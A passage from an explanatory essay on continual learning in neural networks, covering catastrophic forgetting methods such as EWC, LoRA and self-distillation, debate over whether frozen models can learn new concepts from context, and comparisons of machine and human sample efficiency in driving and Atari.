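EWC nevertheless worked well on simple tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then the same digits with their pixels shuffled in a fixed way, then with a series of different shuffles. Ordinary training soon ruined performance on the first task. Restricting changes to all the weights equally preserved it better but kept the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned a long series of shuffles with only a modest rise in errors. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also called *Overcoming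 catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC greatly reduced forgetting on shuffled and rotated digits, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

Atari games were a harder test. The agent played ten games in turn, returning to each several times. The researchers scored each game from 0 for random play to at most 1 for human level, so the maximum total was 10. With ordinary training the total never reached 1. With EWC the agent learned several of the games, but it did worse than ten separate networks would have. It also had help, including a network with about four times the usual number of weights, a few settings reserved for each game, and a store of recent experience from each. But it worked out for itself which game it was playing, and telling it improved the total only modestly.

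Kirkpatrick told reporters in 2017 that the group had demonstrated sequential learning but had not shown that it made learning more efficient. EWC reduced how much skill at old games was lost when the program learned new ones. But the group did not show that knowing the old games made the new ones easier to learn, which is one of the main advantages people get from learning over a lifetime.

### Small sets of added weights

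A developer can avoid all damage to the old weights by not changing them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to customise language models, freezes the existing weights and trains a small addition. If W is one of the network's tables of weights, the adapted network uses

W + B × A

where B is a tall, narrow table and A a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With eight columns in B and eight rows in A, the addition has only 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Removing it restores the original model exactly.

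Transformer compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small corrections but not for turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Dan Biderman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024, when they trained language models further on programming and mathematics. In most of their tests, models trained with LoRA learned less than models with all their weights trained, but they also forgot less.

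Training a separate addition for every skill preserves all the earlier skills, so it technically satisfies the third reading. But the objection to 57 copies of Agent57 with a switch applies here too, because skills stored in separate additions can't help each other. If all the skills share one addition, they can build on each other, but later training can overwrite earlier skills.

### Layers that change at different speeds

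Another approach is to redesign the network so that it can keep learning. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares today's language models to people with a form of amnesia who remember the distant past and the present moment but form no new lasting memories. For a model, the distant past is its training and the present is the text it is processing. In the paper's terms, one part of a standard transformer adapts with every word it reads, while the other parts never change after training.

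Their design fills in the range between by replacing some of the network's layers with a series of blocks that update at different intervals. One block might change every hundred words, another every ten thousand and another every million. The fast blocks adapt to new material quickly but soon lose it, while the slow ones retain it longer. When a fast block forgets something, the network can partly recover it from the slower ones. At any moment, the network updates only the blocks that are due, which limits the computation required.

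Behrouz and colleagues built a model called HOPE on this principle, and it also has a component that learns how to modify itself. Their tests included learning a new language, answering questions about unfamiliar documents and adding new categories to a classification task, and they describe the results as promising. According to Transformer, HOPE beat standard transformers on a number of tests, but the versions built had at most 1.3 billion weights, a tiny fraction of the estimated size of a leading model.

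Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Behrouz's work was not a breakthrough. He said the idea already existed and the design probably only makes a model "forget a little bit less". He also objected that people still prepare the data for such models. To learn as people do, he said, a system would have to gather training data from its own experience and work out what problem it is trying to solve. Behrouz also doubted that his work was enough to solve continual learning.

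Liu's objection about packaged data applies to most experiments on forgetting, in which the researchers decide when one task ends and the next begins. EWC's Atari agent was a partial exception because it detected by itself when the game changed, but the researchers still chose the games and the schedule.

### Staying close to the old model

Language models can learn a series of subjects with little forgetting if training keeps them close to what they would already have written. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) compares two ways of training a model on several subjects in turn. When the model imitated example answers, its average on three tests of general ability fell from 50.4 to 46.2, and it scored 44.4 on the new subjects. When it was trained by distillation on its own answers, a method some developers also use to merge specialist models, it scored 51.3 on general ability and 51.9 on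 the new subjects.

The second method produced more learning and no measurable loss, which is direct evidence against the third reading, at least for subjects that the model already partly knew. This fits the earlier finding that models trained on tasks in sequence kept their skills with reinforcement learning but not with imitation, because in reinforcement learning the model also learns from its own answers. Training in sequence still had a disadvantage, however. When the paper's own method combined teachers for several tasks, the student scored 56.2 on the new subjects and 51.7 on general ability.

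### Different kinds of change

Most of these experiments measure only whether a model keeps what it has learned, but sometimes it should replace it. For example, when an election changes a country's leader, a model needs to update that fact without changing its other knowledge. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) therefore tests eight methods on several kinds of change. Most of its comparisons use the same language model, which has 8 billion weights.

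Two of the methods rewrite the model's instructions or a written playbook of advice instead of changing its weights. Other methods include imitation, reinforcement learning and self-distillation, which trains the model on the outputs of its previous version to keep it close to its earlier behaviour. Still others compress information into small additions to the network or change its weights temporarily.

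| Kind of change | Did comparatively well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated subjects in turn | Self-distillation | Rewriting the instructions |
| Facts that changed on Wikipedia | Reinforcement learning | Self-distillation |
| Share-price reactions over several years | Self-distillation | Reinforcement learning, rewriting the instructions |
| Chains of actions in an email program | A written playbook, imitation (the only two tried) | |

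In the first test, the model studied tool use, then financial questions, then biology, with 500 examples of each. Rewriting the instructions raised the financial score by almost 40% while the model was studying finance, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after biology. Instructions that an algorithm keeps revising for the latest task can thus lose earlier advice, much as a model can lose earlier skills when its weights change. Only one method, a version of self-distillation, finished at or above its starting level in all three subjects.

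The second test used monthly copies of Wikipedia. The researchers trained the model on facts that had changed from one month to the next and also checked its knowledge of facts that had not. Self-distillation lowered the model's score on the unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewriting the instructions produced the best scores on changed facts, up to 0.24, but lowered the score on unchanged ones from 0.32 to 0.26. Reinforcement learning gained only 1.6 points out of 100 on average on the changed facts, but it did so without lowering the score on unchanged ones.

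In the third test, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their shares would rise over the next 30 days. It trained on the reports one year at a time, from 2015 to 2020. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time, and any real pattern is faint. With self-distillation, the model's accuracy eventually reached about 62% on years it had not yet trained on. Reinforcement learning made the model worse, probably because share prices are so noisy that it often rewarded the wrong reasoning. The 62% figure is uncertain because fewer later years were left to test on as training went on.

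The email test came closest to ordinary work because each step depended on earlier ones, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to a message. A playbook of lessons from earlier attempts raised a larger model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Imitating a stronger model raised the 8-billion-weight model's success on chains of that length from 0% to 40.0%, but it completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains.

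The researchers conclude that continual learning is "not a single capability". They also warn against reading their results as a ranking, because a larger model, or one that reasons at length before answering, might behave differently. Their results suggest why no single fix has solved the problem. Keeping a model close to its old behaviour protects it when the new material is unrelated to the old, but hinders learning when the new material contradicts the old.

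### Ten new tasks for an agent that knows 70

In November 2026, *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* tested the third reading directly on agents. It started with TD-MPC2 agents trained on 70 simulated control tasks and added ten more, such as making a two-legged walker run or a robot arm close a box. The agents had up to 100,000 training steps on each new task, during which they could no longer practise the old ones.

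After ordinary further training, the agent kept 34.6% of its average score on the old tasks. Replaying stored experience raised this only to 42%. EWC kept 86% but learned little of the new tasks, because learning them often required changing weights that mattered to the old ones. The paper's method, MACR, kept 93.5% and also learned the new tasks well.

Replay may have done so badly because the store of recordings was small and because these agents learn partly from their own predictions. If an agent has a wrong estimate for an action that never appears in the recordings, it can't correct that estimate without fresh practice on the old tasks, and it soon begins to act on the error.

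MACR also stores recordings of the most successful attempts at the old tasks, but it trains the changed network to give the same outputs on them as the original network did. The individual weights can therefore change as long as the old behaviour stays the same, whereas EWC restricts changes to the weights themselves. MACR also limits weight changes to new combinations of patterns already present in the network. When the researchers removed the matching of outputs, the average score on the old tasks fell from 43.5 to 17.1. When they removed the limit on weight changes instead, it fell to 28.3.

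The method also gives the agent a head start on each new task. After a short period of random movement, it finds the old task whose label best predicts how the body will move and, separately, the one whose label best predicts the rewards. When the walker's new task was running, the method used the label from walking backwards for movement and the label from running backwards for rewards. Before any further training, the agent was better at the new tasks than agents prepared in the other ways.

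This is good evidence that an agent can add several skills and keep most of its old ability. But many of the new tasks closely resembled old ones, and all ten were added in a single round. If each later round also removed 6.5% of the remaining score, about half the original score would be left after ten rounds. The experiment doesn't show whether later losses would be that large, or whether the agent could recover the lost ability with a little practice, as people often can.

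### A model that edits its own weights

All the weight-changing methods so far use an algorithm designed by people to decide how each weight should change. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a language model choose the changes. They gave a Qwen model with 27 billion weights a programming tool and access to its own weights and its marked answers to practice mathematics problems. The model could run itself up to 20 times to test an idea, but the software blocked gradients and every other form of training.

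The model detected that its finished answers were usually right but that many answers never finished. One answer repeated a single sentence 549 times until it ran out of space. The model then edited its weights and compared the edited version with the original on the same problems. The most successful edit raised one setting by 0.5 in each of 48 layers. According to the model's explanation, this made those layers discard old information faster, so the model got stuck less often.

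On 490 new problems, with eight attempts at each, this edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%. The share of answers that ran out of space fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. Unfinished answers count as wrong, so 86% of finished answers were right both before the edit (57.2 of every 66.4) and after it (63.8 of every 73.9). The gain came from finishing more often, so the edit seems to have removed an obstacle to a skill the model already had.

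Fan and colleagues correctly report that over eight sessions the accuracy of the model in use only rose, but this depended on the order of the sessions. Each session began from the original weights, so the edits didn't build on one another. In five sessions the model withdrew its edits or found none worth keeping, and in the other three its edit replaced the one before. Accuracy with those three edits was 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%, in that order. If the sessions had run in reverse, the model in use would have got steadily worse after the first edit. The new problems were also all in mathematics, so the scores don't show whether the edits harmed any other skill.

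In a second experiment, which was openly about repair, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one table of weights in a copy of the model with strong random noise. The copy then solved none of 200 test problems. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupt, examined the copy and found a table whose largest weight was 1,397 times the table's typical weight. It cut the extreme values in that table and in 19 others, after which the copy solved 33.0% of the problems, compared with 58.5% for the original. Cutting the values in the damaged table alone would have brought the copy to 55.0%, so the changes to the other 19 tables lowered its score.

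Although the model had worked only with text, the repair also raised the copy's score on questions about images from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the original. This shows that many skills can depend on a few shared weights, so a careless change can damage many skills at once. Smaller models in the same family did much worse. The 2-billion-weight model never attempted an edit, and the 9-billion-weight model edited itself so badly that its score fell from 47.5% to zero.

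A self-edit would count as learning under the third reading only if it gave a model a new ability, such as playing an unfamiliar game, and left its other skills intact. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model could one day improve itself this way between tasks.

### Reasons to keep weights frozen

Developers also have reasons unrelated to forgetting to keep a released model's weights fixed. Transformer points out that if a model learned from every conversation, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning ones might gradually wear away its original training. Developers also test a model's safety before releasing it, and the computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in January 2026 that those tests may no longer be valid if the model keeps learning after release. This problem would arise even if the model never forgot a skill, because each new thing it learned could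 change its behavior.

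## Whether a model can learn a skill from its context alone

A model whose weights stay frozen can't lose its old skills, so the safest way to add a new one would be to put everything the model needs to know in its input. Language models already learn a good deal this way. Researchers disagree about whether a model can learn a skill from its input when its training covered none of the underlying ideas.

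### Following unfamiliar rules

In-context learning is an improvement in a model's answers that comes from material in its input, with no change to its weights. Let θ stand for the weights, x for a question, y for an answer and c for the added material, such as a rulebook or some worked examples. The material changes the model's probability for each answer from

p(y | x; θ) to p(y | c, x; θ)

In-context learning has taken place if the right answers become more likely.

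This definition covers two very different achievements. A model that reads the rules of an unfamiliar card game may play well because it already understands turns, suits and trumps. Someone who had never come across any game would have to form those ideas first. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the easier achievement, in which the knowledge is new but the model already has the ability to reason with it.

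Experts wrote 500 long documents for the test, including the laws of an invented country and the manual for a fleet of delivery drones, with 1,899 tasks based on them. A model that wasn't given the documents solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. Given the documents, GPT-5.1, the best of ten models from 2025, solved 23.7%. It solved over 40% of the tasks on laws and regulations, but 18.1% of those that involved finding patterns in data or working within a simulated world. The models were therefore learning from the documents, though not reliably.

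An answer passed only if it met all of its task's requirements, which averaged about 17. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements but passed only 22.55% of the tasks. In one of the paper's examples, a model must notice a missing number in a log and print the exact warning that the manual prescribes. Only 281 of the failed answers, about one in five, missed just one requirement. Failed answers met about 64% of their requirements on average, so the paper is too generous in describing most failures as near-misses.

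Zhong and colleagues then had GPT-5.1 list the document's rules before answering and check its draft against the list. This raised its score to 28.14%, whereas general self-criticism with the same amount of computing did not improve it. The lists covered 94.4% of the requirements that concerned such rules. The model could evidently find the rules when told to look for them, but often failed to apply them.

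### Byrnes's argument about imitation

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that a model with frozen weights can't do the harder kind of learning, however long its context. He starts with programs that plainly learn, such as AlphaZero and the deep Q network, DeepMind's early Atari player. A deep Q network's weights change over millions of steps, with later changes building on earlier ones, until it has abilities that nobody demonstrated to it. Byrnes thinks that people's brains learn in broadly the same way over a lifetime.

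Suppose a transformer learns to predict each next move of a deep Q network that is learning the game Breakout over a million moves. Its developer then freezes its weights and lets it play by making the moves it predicts. To keep imitating the deep Q network well for another ten million moves, the transformer would have to keep improving and find tactics it had never seen. The deep Q network would improve by changing its weights, but because the transformer's weights are frozen, it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its activations, the temporary numbers that a network computes as it processes an input.

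Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this by considering every possible program and finding the deep Q network's learning algorithm among them. But training a transformer searches only among the calculations that a transformer can perform, and it settles on whichever comes closest. He thinks none of these would reproduce millions of steps of another network's learning. In his view, the only practical way to get the result of a long learning process is to run the process, with weights that really change. A language model may therefore be able to imitate someone before and after a month of studying mathematics without being able to reproduce the learning that happened in between.

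He warns readers not to conclude that language models are stupid or can never lead to superintelligence. He accepts that a transformer can imitate a few steps of learning, as Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022, but his claim is about long chains of learning.

Experiments on such chains are hard to interpret. Also in 2022, Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer on records of other agents learning by trial and error, and reported that it then improved at new tasks with its weights frozen. Byrnes objects that research of this kind doesn't distinguish between learning how to learn and copying what the teacher eventually did. For example, someone who watches a friend take 20 attempts to beat an opponent in a video game may need only two attempts, because the friend has already found the trick.

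A better test would end the records before the teacher became good, then check whether the imitator surpassed the teacher. One participant in the discussion of Byrnes's argument reported a small result of this kind. A network with a running memory imitated a simple learner choosing among slot machines for 50 rounds, and the network kept learning correctly until round 100. However, that task requires little more than keeping a tally for each machine.

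### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes illustrates his view with a thought experiment. A developer trains a language model on text that contains no linear algebra and nothing that depends on it. Linear algebra is the mathematics of vectors, which are lists of numbers, and matrices, which are grids of numbers that turn one vector into another. The developer then puts one or more linear algebra textbooks in the model's context and asks difficult questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail.

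He expects this because the subject's concepts depend on one another. To understand eigenvectors, for example, a reader must already know what a matrix is and how to multiply a vector by one. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a nonzero vector v that M stretches or shrinks without turning it off its line, so that Mv = λv for some number λ. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the vector (1, 1) into (3, 3), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with λ = 3. It turns (1, 0) into (2, 1), which points in a new direction, so (1, 0) is not an eigenvector. A student can spend weeks on matrices before she reaches eigenvectors, and by then her brain has changed and matrices are familiar, whereas the model's weights don't change as it reads.

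The structure of a transformer makes this worse. The model produces each word in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of lower layers, for the current word and earlier ones. Suppose a model has 80 layers and needs ten of them to work out an unfamiliar concept from its definition. One pass could handle a chain of at most eight new concepts, each depending on the one before. A longer textbook would give the model more to process in parallel, but it wouldn't lengthen the chain. A model trained on linear algebra avoids this difficulty because its weights let it recognise a matrix in the first few layers.

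Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes proposed it, and a failure would be hard to interpret. Removing everything that depends on linear algebra would exclude much of modern physics, statistics and computing, which might make the model generally weaker. To check for this, the developer would need to train a second copy of the model on the same textbooks in the ordinary way. If that copy also failed, frozen weights couldn't be the whole explanation.

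### Replies to Byrnes

Critics in the same discussion pointed out that a model can write as well as read. Each word it writes goes back in at the bottom layer, so the next pass can start from a conclusion reached in the top layers. If a model with 80 layers writes 10,000 words of reasoning, the longest possible chain of steps grows from 80 to 800,000. But a word chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information into the next pass, while the layers work with thousands of numbers for each word.

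Byrnes answered that the model's reasoning is only more text. The textbook presumably explains matrices already, so adding the model's notes just makes it longer, and the model still has to make sense of the longer text in a single pass each time it picks a word. Even if the student could send her notes back to herself before the course, she would still need weeks of study to understand them.

The critics also argued that stored activations can substitute for changes to the weights. As a model reads, it stores some of the activations for each word and uses them to process later words. Suppose one part of a layer multiplies its input by a fixed weight of 2. If the input is 3 and the context adds 1 to it, the output is 2 × (3 + 1) = 8. Without the context, a weight of 8/3 would give the same output from an input of 3. So for any one input, a change in context can have the same effect as a change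 in weights. After writing a sentence that clearly explains matrices, a model might store a useful description of the idea at the end of that sentence, and later passes could retrieve it instead of working it out again.

But the low layers can look up only what low layers stored. The model forms its fullest description of a new concept near the top, and the low layers can get at that description only through the words the model writes. The critics answered that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write in a way that its own low layers can use. It might learn to invent analogies that suit it, try several explanations of one idea and notice when it has failed to understand. The critic who made this case agreed that existing models are bad at this and that reinforcement learning would be an inefficient way to teach it. He also doubted that AI needs to learn new concepts this deeply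 to automate AI research, because models have already learned so many of the relevant ideas in training.

Byrnes is right that a longer context doesn't allow a longer chain of reasoning within one pass. But to rule out learning through written reasoning, he must also assume that no text could make a new concept usable within a few layers, which he asserts without proof. Mathematicians often compress difficult ideas into a good definition or a new symbol. Experiments would have to show whether a model can do the same for itself.

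### Models with knowledge missing

The experiment closest to Byrnes's thought experiment used computer programming. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a language model with 13 billion weights on English text from before 1931. They gave models of this kind a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones. For comparison, they trained models of the same design on web text, which includes a lot of code.

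The historical models did far worse. Their only correct programs were a single line long or made small changes to the examples. In the best case, the input included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. The measure was also lenient, because a model got credit for a problem if any of 100 attempts was right. A model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt would get credit about 87% of the time. Performance improved slowly with model size.

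The novelist Robin Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, compares the model with a clever person from the 1930s, who could learn Python without difficulty. That person would have weeks of practice, a textbook and a computer that shows whether a program works, whereas Levine and colleagues gave their models only a handful of examples. Scanning errors in the old books also held the models back. In controlled tests, training on uncorrected scans gave 30% of the performance that the same amount of computing achieved with text transcribed by people, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Levine and colleagues' result counts against the idea that a few examples are enough to teach a model of this size a wholly new skill, but it doesn't show what a much larger model could do with a full course.

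Artificial languages allow a stricter test, because no training text can contain them. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) gave language models examples from randomly generated languages. The language models did worse than n-gram models, which only count which symbols tend to follow which, even when the language models could reason in writing first. This is striking because n-gram models are so simple, though the language models tested were older ones.

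*Nothing from Something* (2026) withheld the digit zero from small GPT-2-style models. Models pretrained on language learned it faster. They may have drawn on a related idea, such as the meaning of the word "nothing", although the paper leaves this open. If so, how hard a missing concept is to learn depends partly on whether the model already knows closely related ideas. Ordinary language has fewer such ideas for eigenvectors than for zero.

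### Notes and summaries

A model may not need to form new concepts for everyday work. Developers already let models keep written notes, and some people expect better notes to make up for frozen weights. When the model finishes a job, it writes a few short notes that always stay in its context, for instance that a company wants its letters in German. It also writes longer documentation that it can open if needed for a later job.

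The space for notes is limited but large. Suppose a model can take in a million tokens (words and parts of words) and reserves half of them for the current job. If it does ten jobs a day and each adds 1,000 tokens of notes, the other half will fill up in 50 days. If each job adds only 100 tokens, it will take 500 days. By then the developer may have a newer model that can take over the notes and shorten them.

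Writing useful notes is difficult because the model has to identify what information a fresh copy of itself would lack, and when an old note is irrelevant. One proposal is to train this ability directly by giving the notes to a fresh copy, which would attempt a mixture of similar and unrelated tasks. Training would reward the model for the copy's results and penalise it for the length of the notes.

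So far, more elaborate systems don't clearly beat simply keeping past experience in the context. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* measures whether systems improve over a sequence of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain in-context learning ranked first of 12 systems, with an average reward of 0.196. The same model scored 0.185 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and cost about 27% more to run. Old lessons can also be lost from notes, as happened when an algorithm kept rewriting a model's instructions to suit the latest subject.

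Byrnes accepts that notes can store facts. He imagines giving a man from 30,000 BC a database of 1,000 textbooks and asking him to design a cheaper laser scanner. The man could look up the safe energy limit for a pulsed laser, but he wouldn't know what a laser was. A new employee, by contrast, usually knows what letters, customers and deadlines are and only has to learn how this company handles them. Notes work well for that kind of learning, which makes up much of what people mean by learning on the job.

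### Turning a document into weights

Another approach moves the contents of a document from the context into the weights. The usual method, context distillation, has a model answer questions with the document in its context, then trains a copy to give the same answers without the document. This requires a new round of training for every document. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, to read a document and, in one step, output a small LoRA addition to the model's frozen weights.

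If H(c) is the addition for document c, training adjusts the hypernetwork to reduce the difference between

p(y | c, x; θ) and p(y | x; θ + H(c))

over many documents and questions. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a yes-or-no question, if the model with the document gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the model without it gives 0.6, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. It is zero when the two agree.

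On a standard reading test, a model with 2 billion weights and a Doc-to-LoRA addition reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its context. The hypernetwork took less than a second per passage, while ordinary context distillation took more than 100 seconds. In another test, the hypernetwork had to store a four-digit number hidden in irrelevant text. It had trained on texts of up to 256 tokens, but recall stayed nearly perfect up to about 40,000 tokens, five times as many as the model could read at once.

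Both tests cover information that is in the document, and so does the test of a later system for a much larger model, with 284 billion weights. According to *Internalizer* (2026), that model could predict 84.9% of the tokens in an unfamiliar document of up to 4,096 tokens after its hypernetwork had processed it, about 22 percentage points more than without the hypernetwork. This measures how well the model remembers the text, not whether it can use the ideas. Charakorn and colleagues also suspect that their hypernetwork may work as if every later question will be about the document, which would be a drawback in ordinary conversation.

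A model that reads many documents would also collect many additions to its weights. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines the hypernetwork's internal descriptions of several documents before turning them into weights, so that one addition of fixed size covers them all. This worked better than making an addition for each document and then merging them.

Byrnes doesn't count Doc-to-LoRA as the kind of learning he has in mind, and its design supports his view. The hypernetwork learns to reproduce the answers the model would give with the document in its context. If the model couldn't understand the linear algebra textbook there, the added weights would at best reproduce its mistakes. In principle, a system could get around the limit on depth by turning the chapter on matrices into weights before it read the chapter on eigenvectors. But Doc-to-LoRA splits a long document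 into pieces, processes each one separately with the original frozen model and joins the results, so it reads the later chapters without having learned anything from the earlier ones.

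## What a fair comparison with human learning requires

The fourth reading of the claim is that no network learns many skills from about as much experience as a person has. A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less experience to reach a given level. Estimates of people's advantage in sample efficiency range from less than a hundredfold to nearly a millionfold. Much of that spread comes from differences in how experience is counted, mainly whether a person's total starts at birth or at the first lesson.

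### Sharing out early experience

People use their early experience to learn many later skills. A child who learns to judge distances will use that ability to catch balls, cross roads and eventually drive. When a system learns only one skill, all of its experience is counted as part of what it took to learn that skill.

Suppose P hours of general experience prepare a learner for K skills, and each skill then takes R hours of its own practice. If the skills share the preparation equally, each one costs

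P/K + R

hours. The first 17 years of life contain about 99,000 waking hours, at 16 a day. With P at 99,000 and R at 30, someone who learned only one skill would have spent 99,030 hours on it. Someone with 100 skills would have spent 1,020 hours on each, and someone with 1,000 skills only 129, although all three people learn equally well. If one network had many skills, its training could be shared out in the same way, so a comparison of sample efficiency depends partly on how many skills the machine has.

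Equal shares are a crude assumption, because most human skills help only with similar ones. But the formula distinguishes between the total amount needed to produce a skilled learner from nothing and the marginal amount, R, needed to add one more skill. People often confuse the two, and many striking comparisons set a person's marginal amount against a machine's total.

### Learning to drive

Driving is the most popular example. A teenager may need about 30 hours of lessons. By 2026 Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla's customers had covered about 10 billion while supervising the company's driving software. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 7 million hours of driving for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla.

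| Company | Hours of driving | Multiple of the lessons | Multiple of 17 years' waking hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.7 million | 220,000 | 67 |
| Tesla | 333 million | 11 million | 3,400 |

Counting a teenager's experience from birth shrinks the gap by a factor of 3,300. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that Tesla and Waymo have still needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even when the teenager's 16 years of physical experience are included. Tesla's mileage fits that range, but Waymo's road mileage falls well below it.

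Neither mileage is a good measure of training data. Waymo's cars drove those 200 million miles by themselves, so they could already drive before they covered most of that distance. A company may also learn nothing from a quiet hour on a motorway and discard the recording. But Waymo also trains its system on billions of simulated miles, and each billion would add about 340 childhoods at the same speed. The childhood mileage is a poor measure because a child spends few of those 99,000 hours watching traffic.

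The two learners are also held to different standards. A teenager with 30 hours of lessons is a beginner, while a driverless car has to cope with events that most drivers never encounter. A fair comparison would count the machine's experience only up to the point where it first drove as well as the teenager. The car's computer is a further handicap because its memory, 16 gigabytes in Tesla's current one, limits the size of the network that steers, and small networks generally need more data than large ones to perform equally well.

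### What people bring to an unfamiliar game

Video games allow a more controlled test of how much earlier experience helps. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and reaches a door. They gave players the arrow keys but didn't explain the aim. They then made versions of the game that removed things players could take for granted, usually by changing the graphics but not the rules. A different group of 120 people played each version.

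| Version | Average minutes to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 |
| As with the disguised space, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 |
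| All these visual cues removed | 20 |

In the last version, players died 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 in the original, and moved almost at random. Many said they could finish only by memorising the route. The average may understate the difficulty, because many people gave up even though the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. Players could still rely on knowing that things fall and that the left arrow moves a figure left. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they struggled with the game themselves, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

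Knowing what a key or a ladder is for mattered less than the more general assumptions that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. Such assumptions are priors, the things a learner knows or assumes before starting a task.

Dubey and colleagues also tested a learning program that received a reward for curiosity. The main game was too hard for it, so they used a smaller one. People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 actions with familiar pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the program needed about 4 million either way. Removing most of the cues made no significant difference to the program, but it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. Its image network applies the same calculation to every part of the picture, which amounts to a built-in assumption that similar shapes mean similar things.

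These numbers give a rough estimate of how much of the gap the visual cues explain. The program needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people did. If removing every cue slowed people elevenfold in the smaller game, as it did in the larger one, they would need about 33,000 actions, and the program would still need 120 times as many. Visual knowledge would then explain a good part of the gap, but not all of it. The rest would include people's other knowledge and any difference in how well they learn.

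Priors can also be a disadvantage. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues hid rewards in apparently empty space and placed a princess in plain view. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Two hours of Atari

Later programs have matched people on some games with little practice and no knowledge of keys or ladders. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presented EfficientZero, which learns each of 26 Atari games from about two hours of play. On the scale where random play is 0% and the human reference player is 100%, its average score was 190% and its median was 116%. DeepMind's deep Q network had reached an average of 220% and a median of 96%, but with 500 times as much play.

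EfficientZero is a modified version of MuZero, which plans with a learned world model. MuZero trains this model only on rewards, good moves and forecasts of the final result, which provide little information per step. EfficientZero also compares the model's predicted description of the next screen with a description of the actual next screen. Each description contains at least several hundred numbers, so one step of play can correct the model in far more ways.

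EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over the next several steps instead of the reward at each step. In Pong, it's easy to foresee that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to foresee exactly when. The program also updates old recordings. A recording from the first half-hour shows what happened to a much worse player, so the program keeps only the first few rewards from it and uses its model to estimate how the current player would have continued.

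*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) raised the average to 243% and the median to 129% with the same amount of play, but its program beat the human reference player on only 15 of the 26 games. The program scored about 62,000 on Asterix, where the person scored 8,500, and only 100 on Private Eye, where the person scored nearly 70,000. If each game counts for at most 100%, as in the stricter Agent57 comparison, the program's average falls to about 66%. It averaged about 20% on the 11 games it lost. Many of these, such as Private Eye and Seaquest, require long exploration before any large reward, which favors players who can guess what the game is about.

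Both programs learn each game separately, from random weights, so learning all 26 takes 52 hours of play and produces 26 networks. They are therefore evidence that a machine can learn one skill from as little practice as a person, but not that it can learn many. ScaleZero, the agent that learned 26 Atari games in one network, averaged only 39% of the human score. Agents trained separately on each game did no better, so sharing a network was not the main reason for the low score. An agent that learned all 26 games in one network and matched EfficientZero V2's scores would be much stronger evidence against the fourth reading than either agent is alone.

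### Whether imagined practice counts

The two hours include only real play, but EfficientZero also practises inside its own model. When the program appeared, Byrnes compared it to a beginner who plays chess against a computer for 15 minutes, just long enough to learn the rules, and then spends 8,000 years playing against himself in his head. It would be true to say that he had played for only 15 minutes, but misleading about how he became good. Similarly, if later work showed that AlphaZero needed only 100 games with a real board and could have imagined the other 40 million, Byrnes would still regard the 40 million as important for understanding how it learned.

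Others in that discussion pointed out that EfficientZero alternates between real and imagined play, so the beginner should return to a real opponent now and then, which would let him discover rules he had missed in his first 15 minutes. They also defended the usual way of counting, because real experience is often harder to get than computing time, especially for robots. A program that can replace experience with computing therefore has an advantage, even if people can't do the same. EfficientZero needed only about seven hours on four graphics processors for each game.

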